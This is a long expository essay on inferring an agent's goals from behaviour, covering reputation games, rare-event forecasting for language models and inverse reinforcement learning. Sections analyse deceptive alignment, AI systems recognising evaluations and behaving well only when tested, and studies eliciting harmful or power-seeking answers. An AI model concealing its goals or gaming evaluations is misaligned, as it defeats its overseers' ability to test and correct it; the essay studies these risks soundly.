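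Engineers can also add safeguards so that nobody has to settle the question, as the firm does with its second signature. Under the British nuclear industry's guidelines at the time of the 1993 paper, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference is a later attempt to draw conclusions without a trustworthy prior. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes it, an assessor states a few beliefs that they are willing to defend, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the most pessimistic conclusion that any of these priors gives. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives such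 worst cases for a series of trials that each succeed or fail.

In the bank example, the second observer's prior implies an 89 per cent chance that the rate of misuse is at most one in 100,000. If this is the only belief the observer will defend, the least favourable prior consistent with it puts the whole 89 per cent at exactly one in 100,000 and the other 11 per cent at about one in 950. That higher rate is enough to do damage, but still has a 35 per cent chance of producing 1,000 clean transfers. Under this prior, the estimated rate of misuse after those transfers is about 0.00005, and the expected loss on the next transfer is about £53,000, compared with £10,000 under the observer's full prior.

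Two people with quite different priors will get the same £53,000 if they share that one belief, so they can agree on a safeguard without agreeing on the rate. The first observer can't join them, because the belief has a probability of only 0.001 per cent under a flat prior.

Caution also limits what they can learn, because the least favourable prior allows no rate below one in 100,000, and so no clean record can bring the estimate below that figure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* mentions a similar result for autonomous vehicles, that in some circumstances road testing could not demonstrate the required safety. An assessor who can also justify giving some probability to a rate of exactly zero avoids this limit, because a long enough clean record will then favour zero over every other rate.

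### When the tail decides everything

So far the size of the loss has been known, but Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers a loss with no obvious upper limit. In his model, future consumption depends on a random quantity with an unknown spread, s. Observers have a prior proportional to 1/s^k and learn about s from n observations.

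If they knew s, the quantity might follow a normal distribution, in which the probability of extreme outcomes quickly becomes negligible. Averaging over the possible values of s gives a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has much fatter tails. With ten degrees of freedom, an outcome more than three units below the centre is about 5 times as probable as under the standard normal distribution. For more than six units, the ratio is about 67,000. The ratio grows without limit further out, although both probabilities approach zero.

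In the far tail, the density falls roughly as the distance raised to the power −(n + k). Two observers with the same data but values of k that differ by 2 therefore disagree more at greater distances. Each time the distance grows tenfold, the ratio of their densities grows a hundredfold. More data make both tails thinner but don't change how fast that ratio grows.

In this model, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially as outcomes get worse, faster than their probability falls, so its expected value is infinite for any finite n. Weitzman gets a finite answer by assuming a lowest possible level of consumption, which he derives from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If they value avoiding catastrophe at 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is 1 per cent of present consumption, and at 1,000 times it is 0.1 per cent. His "dismal theorem"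 states that, for any fixed amount of data, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as the assumed value of avoiding catastrophe does.

For any given floor, some amount of data would bring the answer close to the truth, but no single amount is enough for every floor. The convergence is therefore pointwise and not uniform, as it was for Lin's ravens.

The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions, including strong aversion to risk at very low levels of consumption. Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He had already accepted in the original paper that a bound on losses, or a prior that gives much less weight to large values of s, would make the answer finite. But he argues that the finite answer then depends heavily on a bound or prior that nobody can justify from the data. He makes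 an exception where there is good reason to think total damage is limited. If the bank can't lose more than it owns, it is such a case, and its observers have to argue about a ratio of 100 but not an infinite loss.

### Rare events in a market

Disagreement about rare events can matter even among people whose forecasts converge. Sandroni (1998), in *Learning, rare events, and recurrent market crashes in frictionless economies*, models a market in which the only uncertainty comes from "sunspots", economists' term for events that affect nothing real. The traders start with different beliefs, which become identical in the limit. If some events are rare, arbitrarily large crashes may still happen infinitely often. Sunspots would have no effect if the traders agreed from the start.

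For example, one trader might give a sunspot on day t a probability of 1/t, while another gives it 1/t². On day 1,000, these are one in a thousand and one in a million. The difference between their forecasts shrinks over time, but the ratio grows, and by that day it is 1,000. If each trader divides their wealth among bets on the possible outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities, a sunspot that day multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 1,000.

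The traders' forecasts for any fixed number of days ahead converge, so their opinions merge weakly. Their opinions don't merge strongly, because the first trader, who treats the days as independent, is certain that sunspots will never stop, and the second is certain that sunspots will eventually stop. If the first trader is right, these transfers of wealth recur forever and get larger.

### Forecasting what a language model rarely does

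Observers of a widely used language model don't have to wait as long. A model that answers a million requests a day encounters a one-in-100,000 situation about ten times a day. If all its copies have the same goal, observers get fifteen opportunities in a day and a half, compared with 120 years for the bookkeeper. But any harm arrives as quickly as the evidence, so developers would like to forecast rare behaviour before release.

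They can also put the same request to a model thousands of times, which nobody can do with a bookkeeper. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to measure a request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A request that has never produced the behaviour may still have a measurable probability of doing so, and that probability is higher for some requests than for others. The method extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities in a small sample of requests to the highest probability in a much larger sample.

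The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues assume a form of tail in which the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by a fixed factor whenever the number of requests grows by a fixed factor. Suppose the highest probability is about 10^(−6) among 100 requests and 10^(−4) among 1,000, so that the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the highest probability will be about 0.2 per cent among 10,000 requests and 1.7 per cent among 100,000.

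They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. In a wider range of tests the figure was 72 per cent, and the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time.

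In another test, closer to the question of goals, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the small sample had made that choice the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. A model may also act differently in less artificial settings than its answers suggest.

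Forecasts of rare events depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. The team used 1,000 requests to forecast how often requests would exceed a given elicitation probability, and their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 6. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to the same sample was typically off by a factor of about 11,000. Two observers who assume different tail shapes can therefore disagree as badly as two with different priors, although they can check their assumptions about the tail on a larger sample.

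Measuring a small probability by sampling directly from a model takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed by altering the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version once in five, with each harmful answer 2,000 times as probable as before. Then 500 samples from the altered version contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000. Adding these weights and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1/10,000. With 500 samples from the original, there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answer.

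In their tests, this matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The tests also showed that asking a model only once can miss harmful answers. One open model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6 per cent of a set of harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them in 10,000 tries. Small changes in wording also mattered. Paraphrasing one request raised the estimated probability that another model, Phi-4, would give a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

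Both teams assume that future requests will come from the same source as their sample, although Jones and colleagues point out that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their requests to it. The forecasts also work only if harmful behaviour becomes gradually more likely towards the tail, which might not happen with a goal like T. If only one request in 100,000 gives the model unguarded control of something valuable, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. If it includes none, the ten highest values all come from requests on which A and T lead to the same behaviour, and an observer who takes T seriously has no reason to trust the extrapolation.

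The estimates also depend on a second language model that judges which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that the judge doesn't detect, and those answers would then be recorded as harmless.

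## What if the agent has reason to conceal its goal until a decisive moment?

The unguarded transfers in the last section came at random, and a bookkeeper with goal T took about half of them. A more patient thief would let most of them pass. Suppose one transfer a month goes unguarded. Ninety-nine in a hundred of these are for £10,000, and the rest are for £1 million. The bookkeeper can steal only once, because the firm notices any theft within a day, and values money next month at 0.99 times the same money now. If V is the value of waiting for £1 million, then

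V = 0.99 × (0.01 × £1,000,000 + 0.99 × V),

so V is about £497,000. Taking £10,000 would mean giving up something worth about fifty times as much. This bookkeeper therefore handles every small transfer properly, just as one with goal A does.

Economists call it pooling when agents with different goals take the same action because one of them would lose by being recognised. Requiring two signatures on every payment would also make A and T look alike, but by removing the opportunity to steal, whereas here the thief could steal every month and chooses not to.

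Observers can disagree about how patient a thief would be. Suppose two observers start at odds of 32 to 1 for T and then see fifteen small transfers go through properly. The first assumes, as in the last section, that a thief takes half of all unguarded transfers, and ends up at about 1,000 to 1 for A. The second assumes that a thief would wait for £1 million, and so stays at 32 to 1 for T. They would learn a lot from the first £1 million transfer, but the average wait for one is more than eight years.

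The thief behaves well only because of the large sums to come. If £1 million transfers came less often than about once in 9,800 months, the thief would gain more by taking the first £10,000, and the observers would know its goal within weeks.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a general model of this incentive. One agent is unsure of another's motives and must decide whether to trust it, judging only by what it does. The other agent becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate information or useful service. An enemy therefore has reason to serve as well as a friend would, until the stakes are high enough that it gains more by exploiting its reputation than by keeping it.

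Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, let the parties choose how the stakes change over time. An adviser knows which of two states the world is in. An investor acts on the advice but may secretly want every decision to be higher than the adviser would like. Once she makes a biased decision, the adviser stops telling her anything useful. In a version with two decisions and a bias as large as the gap between the two states, hiding the bias lowers her payoff by 1 for each unit at stake in the first decision, and being exposed lowers it by 1/4 for each unit at stake in the second. She will hide it only if the second decision matters at least four times as much as the first.

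If the possible bias is large and the investor's reputation is poor, the best arrangement for both sides is to start small and raise the stakes. A biased investor will then reveal her bias with some probability, so good decisions are weak evidence that an investor is unbiased. But the larger the possible bias, the more of the total stake has to come late, when a betrayal does the most damage.

### The chain store

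The economist Reinhard Selten had posed the question of how long pooling can last when everyone knows when the relationship will end as a puzzle about a chain store that faces a series of rivals, one in each town. Each rival either enters the market or stays out, and the chain responds to entry by fighting a price war or giving in. If the rival stays out, the chain earns a and the rival earns 0. If the rival enters and the chain gives in, the chain earns 0 and the rival earns b. If the rival enters and the chain fights, the chain earns −1 and the rival earns b − 1. Here a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1.

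The chain gives in to its rival in the last town because there are no later rivals to deter. Fighting in the second-last town would therefore deter nobody, so the chain gives in there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Every rival enters and the chain never fights, though most people would expect it to fight early on to keep later rivals out.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small probability that the chain is tough, meaning it would rather fight than give in. A weak chain then has a reason to fight, because giving in would prove it is weak. The table shows their equilibrium when b is 1/2 and the rivals initially think the chain is tough with probability 0.1.

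| Rivals left | Probability that the chain is tough, if it has never given in | What the rival does | What a weak chain does if the rival enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.10 | Stays out | Fights |
| 4 | 0.10 | Stays out | Fights with probability 7/9 |
| 3 | 0.10 | Enters | Fights with probability 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Enters or stays out at random | Fights with probability 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.25 or 0.50 | Enters at 0.25, chooses at random at 0.50 | Gives in |

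With a hundred rivals, nobody enters in the first 97 towns, so the posterior stays equal to the prior. A rival who entered one of the first 96 by mistake would learn nothing, because the chain would fight whether it was weak or tough.

With three rivals left, the weak chain is indifferent between fighting and not fighting, because fighting costs it 1 and keeps the next rival out with probability 1/a, which is worth 1 on average. It fights a third of the time. A tough chain always fights, so seeing a fight triples the odds that the chain is tough from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.25.

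Now suppose two outsiders watch the game without affecting it. One starts with the same probability as the rivals that the chain is tough, and the other starts with 0.01, so their odds differ by a factor of eleven. Their probabilities don't change over the ninety-seven towns where no rival enters. If the chain fights when three rivals are left and again when two are left, the outsiders' probabilities rise to 0.50 and 0.08. They agree only if the last rival enters, because only a tough chain would then fight. If the last rival stays out, they never learn whether the chain is tough.

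In general, a weak chain is sure to fight if challenged until the number of rivals left falls to k, the smallest whole number for which b^k is below the prior probability of toughness. k grows only slowly as the prior shrinks. If the prior is one in a thousand, k is 10.

The result holds only if the chain cares enough about the future. If it values a payoff in the next town at less than 1/(a + 1) of the same payoff now, it gives in at the first challenge. But the result can hold even when every rival knows the chain is weak. Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that such a chain may still fight, as long as the rivals aren't sure that the other rivals know this. So observers could agree completely on an agent's goal while it behaves as if it had a different one.

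### Noise in an endless game

In Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals see exactly what the chain store did. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove that if observers see only noisy signs of behaviour and the game never ends, a false reputation can't last forever.

Suppose a firm serves a new customer every week. The customer orders a customised product if they expect the firm to work hard, and a standard one otherwise. An ordinary firm earns 2 by working hard on a customised product and 3 by slacking on it, but only 1 by slacking on a standard one. There is a small chance that the firm is of a kind that always works hard. Customers see whether earlier products turned out well, but not how hard the firm worked on them. A ​product is more likely to turn out well after hard work, but it can turn out well or badly either way.

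An ordinary firm would like to pass for the hard-working kind, and Cripps and colleagues show that in every equilibrium the customers eventually find it out. Their probability that it is the hard-working kind tends to zero, with probability 1. The proof requires that:

- every signal can occur whatever the firm does;
- customers with enough signals could tell one constant level of effort from another;
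- customers have a single best response to hard work, and working hard is not the ordinary firm's best response to that.

The argument is by contradiction. The customers' probability is a martingale, like the gambler's capital in the proof of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, so it approaches a limit. Suppose the firm is ordinary and the limit is above zero. Then new signals have almost stopped changing the customers' minds. Since the signals would reveal a difference in effort, the customers must expect an ordinary firm to work just as hard as the other kind, so they order the customised product whatever the latest signal.

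The firm sees every signal the customers see, and eventually works out that another bad signal won't hurt it. It then does better by slacking. But the customers were expecting it to work hard, and in equilibrium they can't be wrong about that, so the limit must be zero.

In practice, the firm loses its reputation through lapses that each seem harmless. Suppose the accounts balance in 95 per cent of weeks when the bookkeeper is honest, and in 90 per cent of weeks when the bookkeeper skims cash. If observers think honesty is 99 times as likely as dishonesty, one bad week can at most halve those odds, lowering their probability of honesty from 99 to 98 per cent. A dishonest bookkeeper may well think the cash is worth that loss. But the same reasoning applies in later weeks, and the evidence accumulates.

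Under these conditions, any two observers who start with some doubt about the firm, and who understand how each kind behaves, end up agreeing that it is the ordinary kind, however different their priors. How long this takes depends on how often the agent gives in to temptation. If a bookkeeper skims every week, observers gain about 0.03 bits of evidence a week and reach ten bits in six and a half years. If the bookkeeper skims in a tenth of weeks, chosen at random, observers gain about 0.0004 bits a week and need more than 500 years to reach ten bits.

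A reputation can therefore be very valuable to an agent that is certain to lose it. In 1992 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved that a sufficiently patient firm earns on average almost as much as if it could commit itself to hard work, however small the initial chance that it is the hard-working kind. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain why this is consistent with the later result by Cripps and colleagues. Fudenberg and Levine fix the customers' prior and then consider firms patient enough for the early years to be profitable. Cripps and colleagues instead fix the firm's patience and show that customers' opinion of the firm eventually falls so low that rebuilding it is no longer worth the effort.

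### Why a single act escapes the result

The slacking firm is tempted every week, and the noise hides each lapse. But for the patient thief at the start of this section, small thefts aren't worth it, because any theft would end the job and forfeit the chance of £1 million. The thief's best action in every ordinary month is to handle small transfers honestly, so the observers have no lapses to add up.

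This depends on the firm noticing small thefts. If skimming a little cash carried hardly any risk, a thief who liked cash would do it, and the observers would gradually find out. But an agent might have no use for small gains. A bookkeeper whose only aim was to take over the firm wouldn't take the petty cash, however badly the firm guarded it.

An irreversible act also ends the game. In the endless game, observers who learn the truth in year fifty can act on it from then on, but a theft of everything the firm owns reveals the truth only as the loss occurs. A fixed end date has a similar effect. The theorem concerns the limit, so it doesn't rule out an ordinary firm keeping its reputation throughout a forty-year contract.

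Mailath and Samuelson are uneasy about relying on pooling that lasts forever. With perfect monitoring, they can easily construct equilibria in which an ordinary firm works hard in every period and customers never learn what kind of firm it is. But these equilibria have no counterpart when monitoring is noisy, as most real monitoring is. This is a good reason to doubt a permanent pretence that requires the agent to give something up every day, but a weaker reason to doubt a pretence in which the agent gives up nothing it wants while it waits.

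Observers may also learn about an agent from something other than its behaviour. Mailath and Samuelson discuss customers who get an outside signal each period about what kind of firm they face, and the firm can't influence that signal. If the signal is right 60 per cent of the time, it supplies about 0.12 bits of evidence a period on average, so ten bits take about 85 periods, even if the firm behaves perfectly. If the signals are noisy enough, a patient firm still gets some guaranteed benefit from the chance that it is the hard-working kind. When customers have almost decided that the firm is ordinary and expect it to slack, working hard surprises them and sharply raises their opinion of it. This can happen again after the outside signals lower that opinion.

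### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argues that training could put an AI system in the thief's position, a possibility it calls deceptive alignment. Training adjusts a system whenever it behaves in ways its developers don't want, so a system with a goal they don't want might behave well to keep that goal from being changed. According to the paper, the system must care about what happens after the current round of training, understand that its developers are selecting it for certain behaviour, and expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

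If all three hold, the system, like the thief, has a lot to lose by being recognised and little to lose by behaving well in training. A system with the intended goal and one concealing a different goal then produce the same training record, so the likelihood ratio between them is one. The debate has therefore been largely about the prior.

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith put the probability at about 25 per cent that training goal-directed, sufficiently sophisticated systems with standard methods would produce one that does well in training as a way of gaining power later. He takes seriously the argument that a very wide range of long-term goals would give a system reason to do this, while only a few goals are the ones its developers intended. He also considers reasons for doubt. Concealing a goal helps the system only if good behaviour prevents training from changing that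 goal, and the extra reasoning required might make the system perform slightly worse than one whose goal is simply to do the task.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that counting goals is a bad way to set a prior. The same method would predict that neural networks fail on every new example, because far more of the functions that fit the training data get new examples wrong than right. In practice, networks often do well. They suggest a probability of perhaps 0.1 per cent or less for this kind of concealment.

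Their argument is a strong objection to giving every possible goal equal weight, since training clearly favours some functions over others. But success on new examples isn't itself evidence against deceptive alignment, because a system that concealed its goal would succeed on them too. To settle the prior, researchers need to know which goals training favours, much as observers of the CoinRun agent needed to know what a network learns easily.

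The two estimates don't concern exactly the same question, but as prior odds they differ by a factor of about 333, or 8.4 bits. If the pooling is perfect, no amount of training changes that factor or the difference between the probabilities.

### Tests that the agent can recognise

Developers also test their systems before release, and a system might be able to tell that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a problem of identifiability. An evaluation regime is a finite procedure that lets the evaluator see the agent's behaviour in a limited set of interactions. The agent is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal correlated with the regime.

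The main theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour only within the finite set, that the agent reacts to the signal under some of the possible hypotheses, and that at least two hypotheses agree on everything within the set but not outside it. It follows that no test confined to the set can tell those two apart. The proof is short because the third assumption nearly states the conclusion. An evaluator whose prior rules out such pairs can reject that assumption, so observers with different priors can still disagree about whether the theorem applies.

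Evaluation awareness in this sense needn't involve a plan to deceive. A system that does worse when the format of a request is unfamiliar also counts, and Santos-Grueiro points out that observers can't distinguish this fragility from deliberate concealment by looking at behaviour within the tests.

To illustrate the theorem, Santos-Grueiro simulated two agents crossing a grid with deadly lava. The first always took the safe route. The second took the safe route only when it saw a feature that all the test layouts shared. In the tests, the first agent failed in 0.009 per cent of runs and the second in 0.008 per cent. In later layouts, half of which lacked the feature, the first failed in 0.024 per cent of runs and the second in 48 per cent. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one harmless label under evaluation and another in ordinary use. It did so every time on new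 requests, but mostly failed to when the instructions identifying the setting were reworded. Because the model was deliberately trained to behave differently in the two settings, the experiment shows that such models can exist but not how often ordinary training produces them.

A more useful result limits how far behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in use. Let R be the setting, a test or real use, each equally likely, and let Z be everything the agent can observe. The agent's action depends on R only through Z, so the total variation distance between its actions in the two settings is at most

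√(2 × I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) is the mutual information, the amount that Z reveals about R, measured in natural units. If an agent can guess the setting correctly 60 per cent of the time, I(Z; R) is 0.020 and the distance is at most 0.20. An agent that misbehaved whenever it guessed that it was in real use would do so in 60 per cent of real cases, but also in 40 per cent of tests, so its developers would soon notice.

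The bound limits how often behaviour differs, but not how much harm results. Suppose some sign appears in one real case in 100,000 and never in a test. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees the sign would never misbehave in a test, and its behaviour would differ in only 0.001% of real cases. That small difference would still matter if each such case could cost £1 billion.

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI models' behaviour changes when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the tests, and the researchers found evidence that this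 recognition made covert actions rarer. They therefore couldn't rule out that it caused part of the improvement.

Tests still provide evidence if the agent sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose a system that conceals its goal recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in half of the others. It then passes 90 per cent of tests. If a system with the intended goal passes all of them, each pass provides about 0.15 bits of evidence against concealment, and about 55 passes in a row would lower an observer's probability of concealment from 25 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the concealing system recognises 99.9 per cent of tests, the same change takes about 11,600 passes.

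These figures assume that the agent's mistakes are independent from one test to the next, and that it acts whenever it guesses that nobody is testing it. An agent that acted only when it was nearly certain of this would give its developers even less evidence per test, but it would also pass up many real opportunities that it mistook for tests.

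## Can a goal be inferred while the agent is still learning?

The patient thief knew exactly how to get what it wanted, but a trainee bookkeeper may want correct accounts without yet knowing how to produce them, so the trainee's early entries partly reflect ignorance.

Suppose a trainee matches payments to invoices each day, either by reference number or by amount. Matching by number balances the accounts on 90 per cent of days, but lets the trainee finish by five o'clock on only 60 per cent. Matching by amount balances them on 60 per cent of days and lets the trainee finish by five on 90 per cent. The observers know these figures, so they expect a bookkeeper with goal A to match by number and one with goal S to match by amount. The trainee doesn't know them and can learn them only by trying both methods. Statisticians call this kind of repeated choice between two options with unknown payoffs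 a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine.

The trainee has goal A and happens to start by matching amounts. The accounts balance for three days but not on the fourth, so on the fifth day the trainee tries reference numbers. The first observer assumes the trainee is a competent bookkeeper who picks the better method for their goal 90 per cent of the time. Each day of matching by amount then multiplies the odds for S by nine, and each day of matching by number divides them by nine. If this observer started at even odds, the odds for S are 729 to 1 after five days.

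The second observer assumes that the trainee picks the first method by tossing a coin, keeps a method after a good day and switches after a bad one. For goal A, a good day is one when the accounts balance, and for goal S it is one that ends by five. The probabilities of the five choices are

- under goal A: ½ × 0.6³ × 0.4 = 0.043;
- under goal S: ½ × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.036.

This observer ends up at about 1.2 to 1 for A.

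The first observer's mistake doesn't last. A trainee who has goal A and follows this rule matches by number on 80 per cent of days in the long run, which gives the first observer about 1.9 bits of evidence a day for A. The observer returns to even odds in about five days. If the trainee made the choice only once a year, when closing the annual accounts, this would take about five years.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, simulated learners who chose five times among four options, each following one of five learning rules. Observers estimated the payoffs from the choices alone. Under three of the five rules, an observer who wrongly assumed that the learner already knew the best option gave the true payoffs a lower probability after the five choices than before them. An observer who assumed the correct learning rule did better under all five.

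### What improvement reveals

A learner's behaviour also provides evidence about its goal that an expert's behaviour doesn't. A competent driver stays away from the dangerous parts of a circuit, so an observer can't see how the driver would respond to them. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, point out that a driver who is still learning the circuit gets into such situations and shows which ones to avoid. The changes a learner makes to its behaviour are also evidence, because they show what it counts as better.

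Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume a particular rule for these changes. The learner works out Q₁(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on with its present policy π₁. That value includes a bonus for varying its actions, weighted by λ. It then adopts the policy

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp( Q₁(s, a) / λ ).

An observer who knows both policies can recover Q₁ from the new one, up to a constant in each state. Since the observer also knows how the environment works, they can use π₁ to calculate what the learner expects to gain later and subtract it from Q₁, leaving the immediate reward. Jacq and colleagues prove that two consecutive policies determine the reward up to potential shaping if the observer also knows the discount factor and λ.

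An observer can therefore learn as much from two clumsy policies as from the finished policy of a noisy optimiser, but watching further improvements doesn't narrow the class. Jacq and colleagues also prove that rewards related by shaping produce the same improvement from any starting policy. A trainee who enjoys checking and one who likes the accounts to be in order would improve in the same steps.

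The first test used a small grid world. The learner's first policy moved at random and scored −19.7, and its second scored 0.72. An agent trained on the reward inferred from these two policies scored 5.68, the best possible. In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 moves from each policy, assumed the wrong λ, and watched four kinds of learner, three of which didn't follow the assumed rule. The agent trained on the inferred reward beat the learner's best score in three cases. In the fourth, where the learner used a standard algorithm called Q-learning, the agent scored 3.65 against the learner's 3.99, a difference well within the variation between runs. These scores show that the inferred reward leads to good behaviour, but a different reward in the same class would too.

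Ramponi and her co-authors assume instead that the learner changes its policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the observer knows, such as the distance to a target. If w stands for the weights, then

change in policy = learning rate × G × w,

where G describes how the expected total of each feature responds to a small change in the policy. The observer estimates G from the learner's behaviour and picks the weights that best fit the observed changes.

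The error in the weights shrinks as the observer sees more behaviour from each policy. Watching more steps helps less, because the bound on this error includes an error from estimating G that extra steps don't remove. A learner that has already reached its best policy stops changing, so this method has no changes from which to infer its goal.

On a grid with five regions of different value, Ramponi and colleagues' method recovered the weights from a single step when the observer had enough data. It also worked for four kinds of learner, including Q-learning. In simulations of a hopping robot and a robot arm, it found rewards that a new agent could learn from, while Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the hopping robot. But Ramponi and colleagues gave their method a short list of relevant features, while the other method had to represent the reward with a neural network, so the comparison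 doesn't show which assumption about learning is better.

### How long a learner keeps trying

The time a learner takes to give up on an option can show how much worse that option is. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, study learners that follow either of two standard bandit algorithms. One of these tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option once its average payoff is clearly behind the best. For a learner with T choices to make that has tried each option n times, "clearly" means by more than

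2 √(2 ln T / n).

The learner drops the option at about the time this threshold falls to the true gap between the payoffs, so an observer can estimate the gap from the threshold at that time. Suppose the trainee has 10,000 choices to make. If the trainee stops matching by amount after about 820 tries of each method, the estimated gap is about 0.30, which is the true gap for goal A. If the trainee stops after 295 tries, the estimate is about 0.50.

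Guo and colleagues prove that the error of such estimates falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner tried the worse option, and that no method can do much better. Learners that explore more lose more reward, but their choices allow more accurate estimates. Simulations confirmed this. They also ran a test on battery lifetime data, which came partly from real experiments and partly from physical simulations. An algorithm searched for the best of 20 charging methods, and an observer who saw only its choices estimated the lifetimes more accurately as the number of choices grew.

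Chan and colleagues found something similar for assistants, which see what a learner asks for and then choose an option for it. A learner that keeps an option after a success and switches after a failure never settles on the best one. But an assistant that knows this rule can work out every outcome, because the learner's next request always shows whether the last choice succeeded. With an assistant trained for this rule, the learner lost only slightly more reward than the best learner did alone.

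### Strange goal, false belief or odd way of learning

Observers of a learner need a prior over more than goals. The probability of the record D under a goal g is now

P(D | g) = Σ P(D | g, b, r) P(b, r | g),

where the sum runs over the learner's possible initial beliefs b and learning rules r. Two observers can agree about which goals are likely and still compute different likelihood ratios, because they disagree about what trainees believe or how they learn.

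Different combinations of learning rule and goal can produce the same behavior. In the equation that Ramponi and her co-authors use, doubling the learning rate and halving every weight gives exactly the same changes in policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the observer knows the learning rate. Similarly, a trainee may drop a method early because it is much worse or because the trainee is impatient. Guo and colleagues point out that an observer who doesn't know how cautious the learner is can estimate how far each method falls short of the best only up to a common scale. The observer could still conclude that one method falls twice as far short as another.

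An assistant that assumes the wrong learning rule can leave the learner worse off. Chan and colleagues trained assistants for various learning rules, then paired each with learners that followed other rules. One kind of learner usually chose the option with the best average so far and sometimes chose at random. An assistant trained for that rule increased the learner's total reward, but every assistant trained for a different rule reduced it.

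False beliefs can also make one goal look like another. Suppose a trainee with goal A matched payments by amount for 20 days in an old job, and the accounts balanced on 19 of them. The trainee expects matching by number to balance the accounts 80 per cent of the time, and always uses whichever method seems better. After n days in the new job, the trainee's estimate for matching by amount is about

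(19 + 0.6n) / (20 + n),

which falls below 0.8 after 15 days. If the old job had lasted 200 days with the same success rate, this would take 150 days. Until then, the trainee does the same as a bookkeeper with goal S who knows the faster method, and the observers' odds between these two explanations don't change.

Once the trainee switches to matching by number, the observers can rule out that bookkeeper. But a trainee who expects matching by number to balance the accounts only half the time will never switch, because the trainee's estimate for matching by amount tends to 60 per cent. This trainee never learns that matching by number works on 90 per cent of days. An observer who thinks trainees often have such beliefs and one who thinks they rarely do will disagree about the goal however long they watch. The trainee is in the same position as the director who kept the two-signature rule,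 which prevented anyone from testing the suspicion behind it.

### Learners that converge and learners that stop

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, work out what observers can recover under two other assumptions about the learner. In the first, the learner is a noisy optimiser that acts on its current estimates of the rewards. These estimates approach the truth quickly enough that their average error tends to zero. The observer knows α, which measures how reliably the learner picks good actions, but not the details of how it learns.

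The observer can then simply count choices. For two options, the estimated difference in reward is

(1/α) × ln( share of first option / share of second option ).

Suppose α is 1 and a trainee chooses at random for 100 days, then matches by number 90 per cent of the time. The true difference is 2.20. The observer's estimate is 1.82 after 1,000 days and 2.15 after 10,000. The estimate gets closer to the true value because the early choices, though they stay in the record, make up a shrinking share of it.

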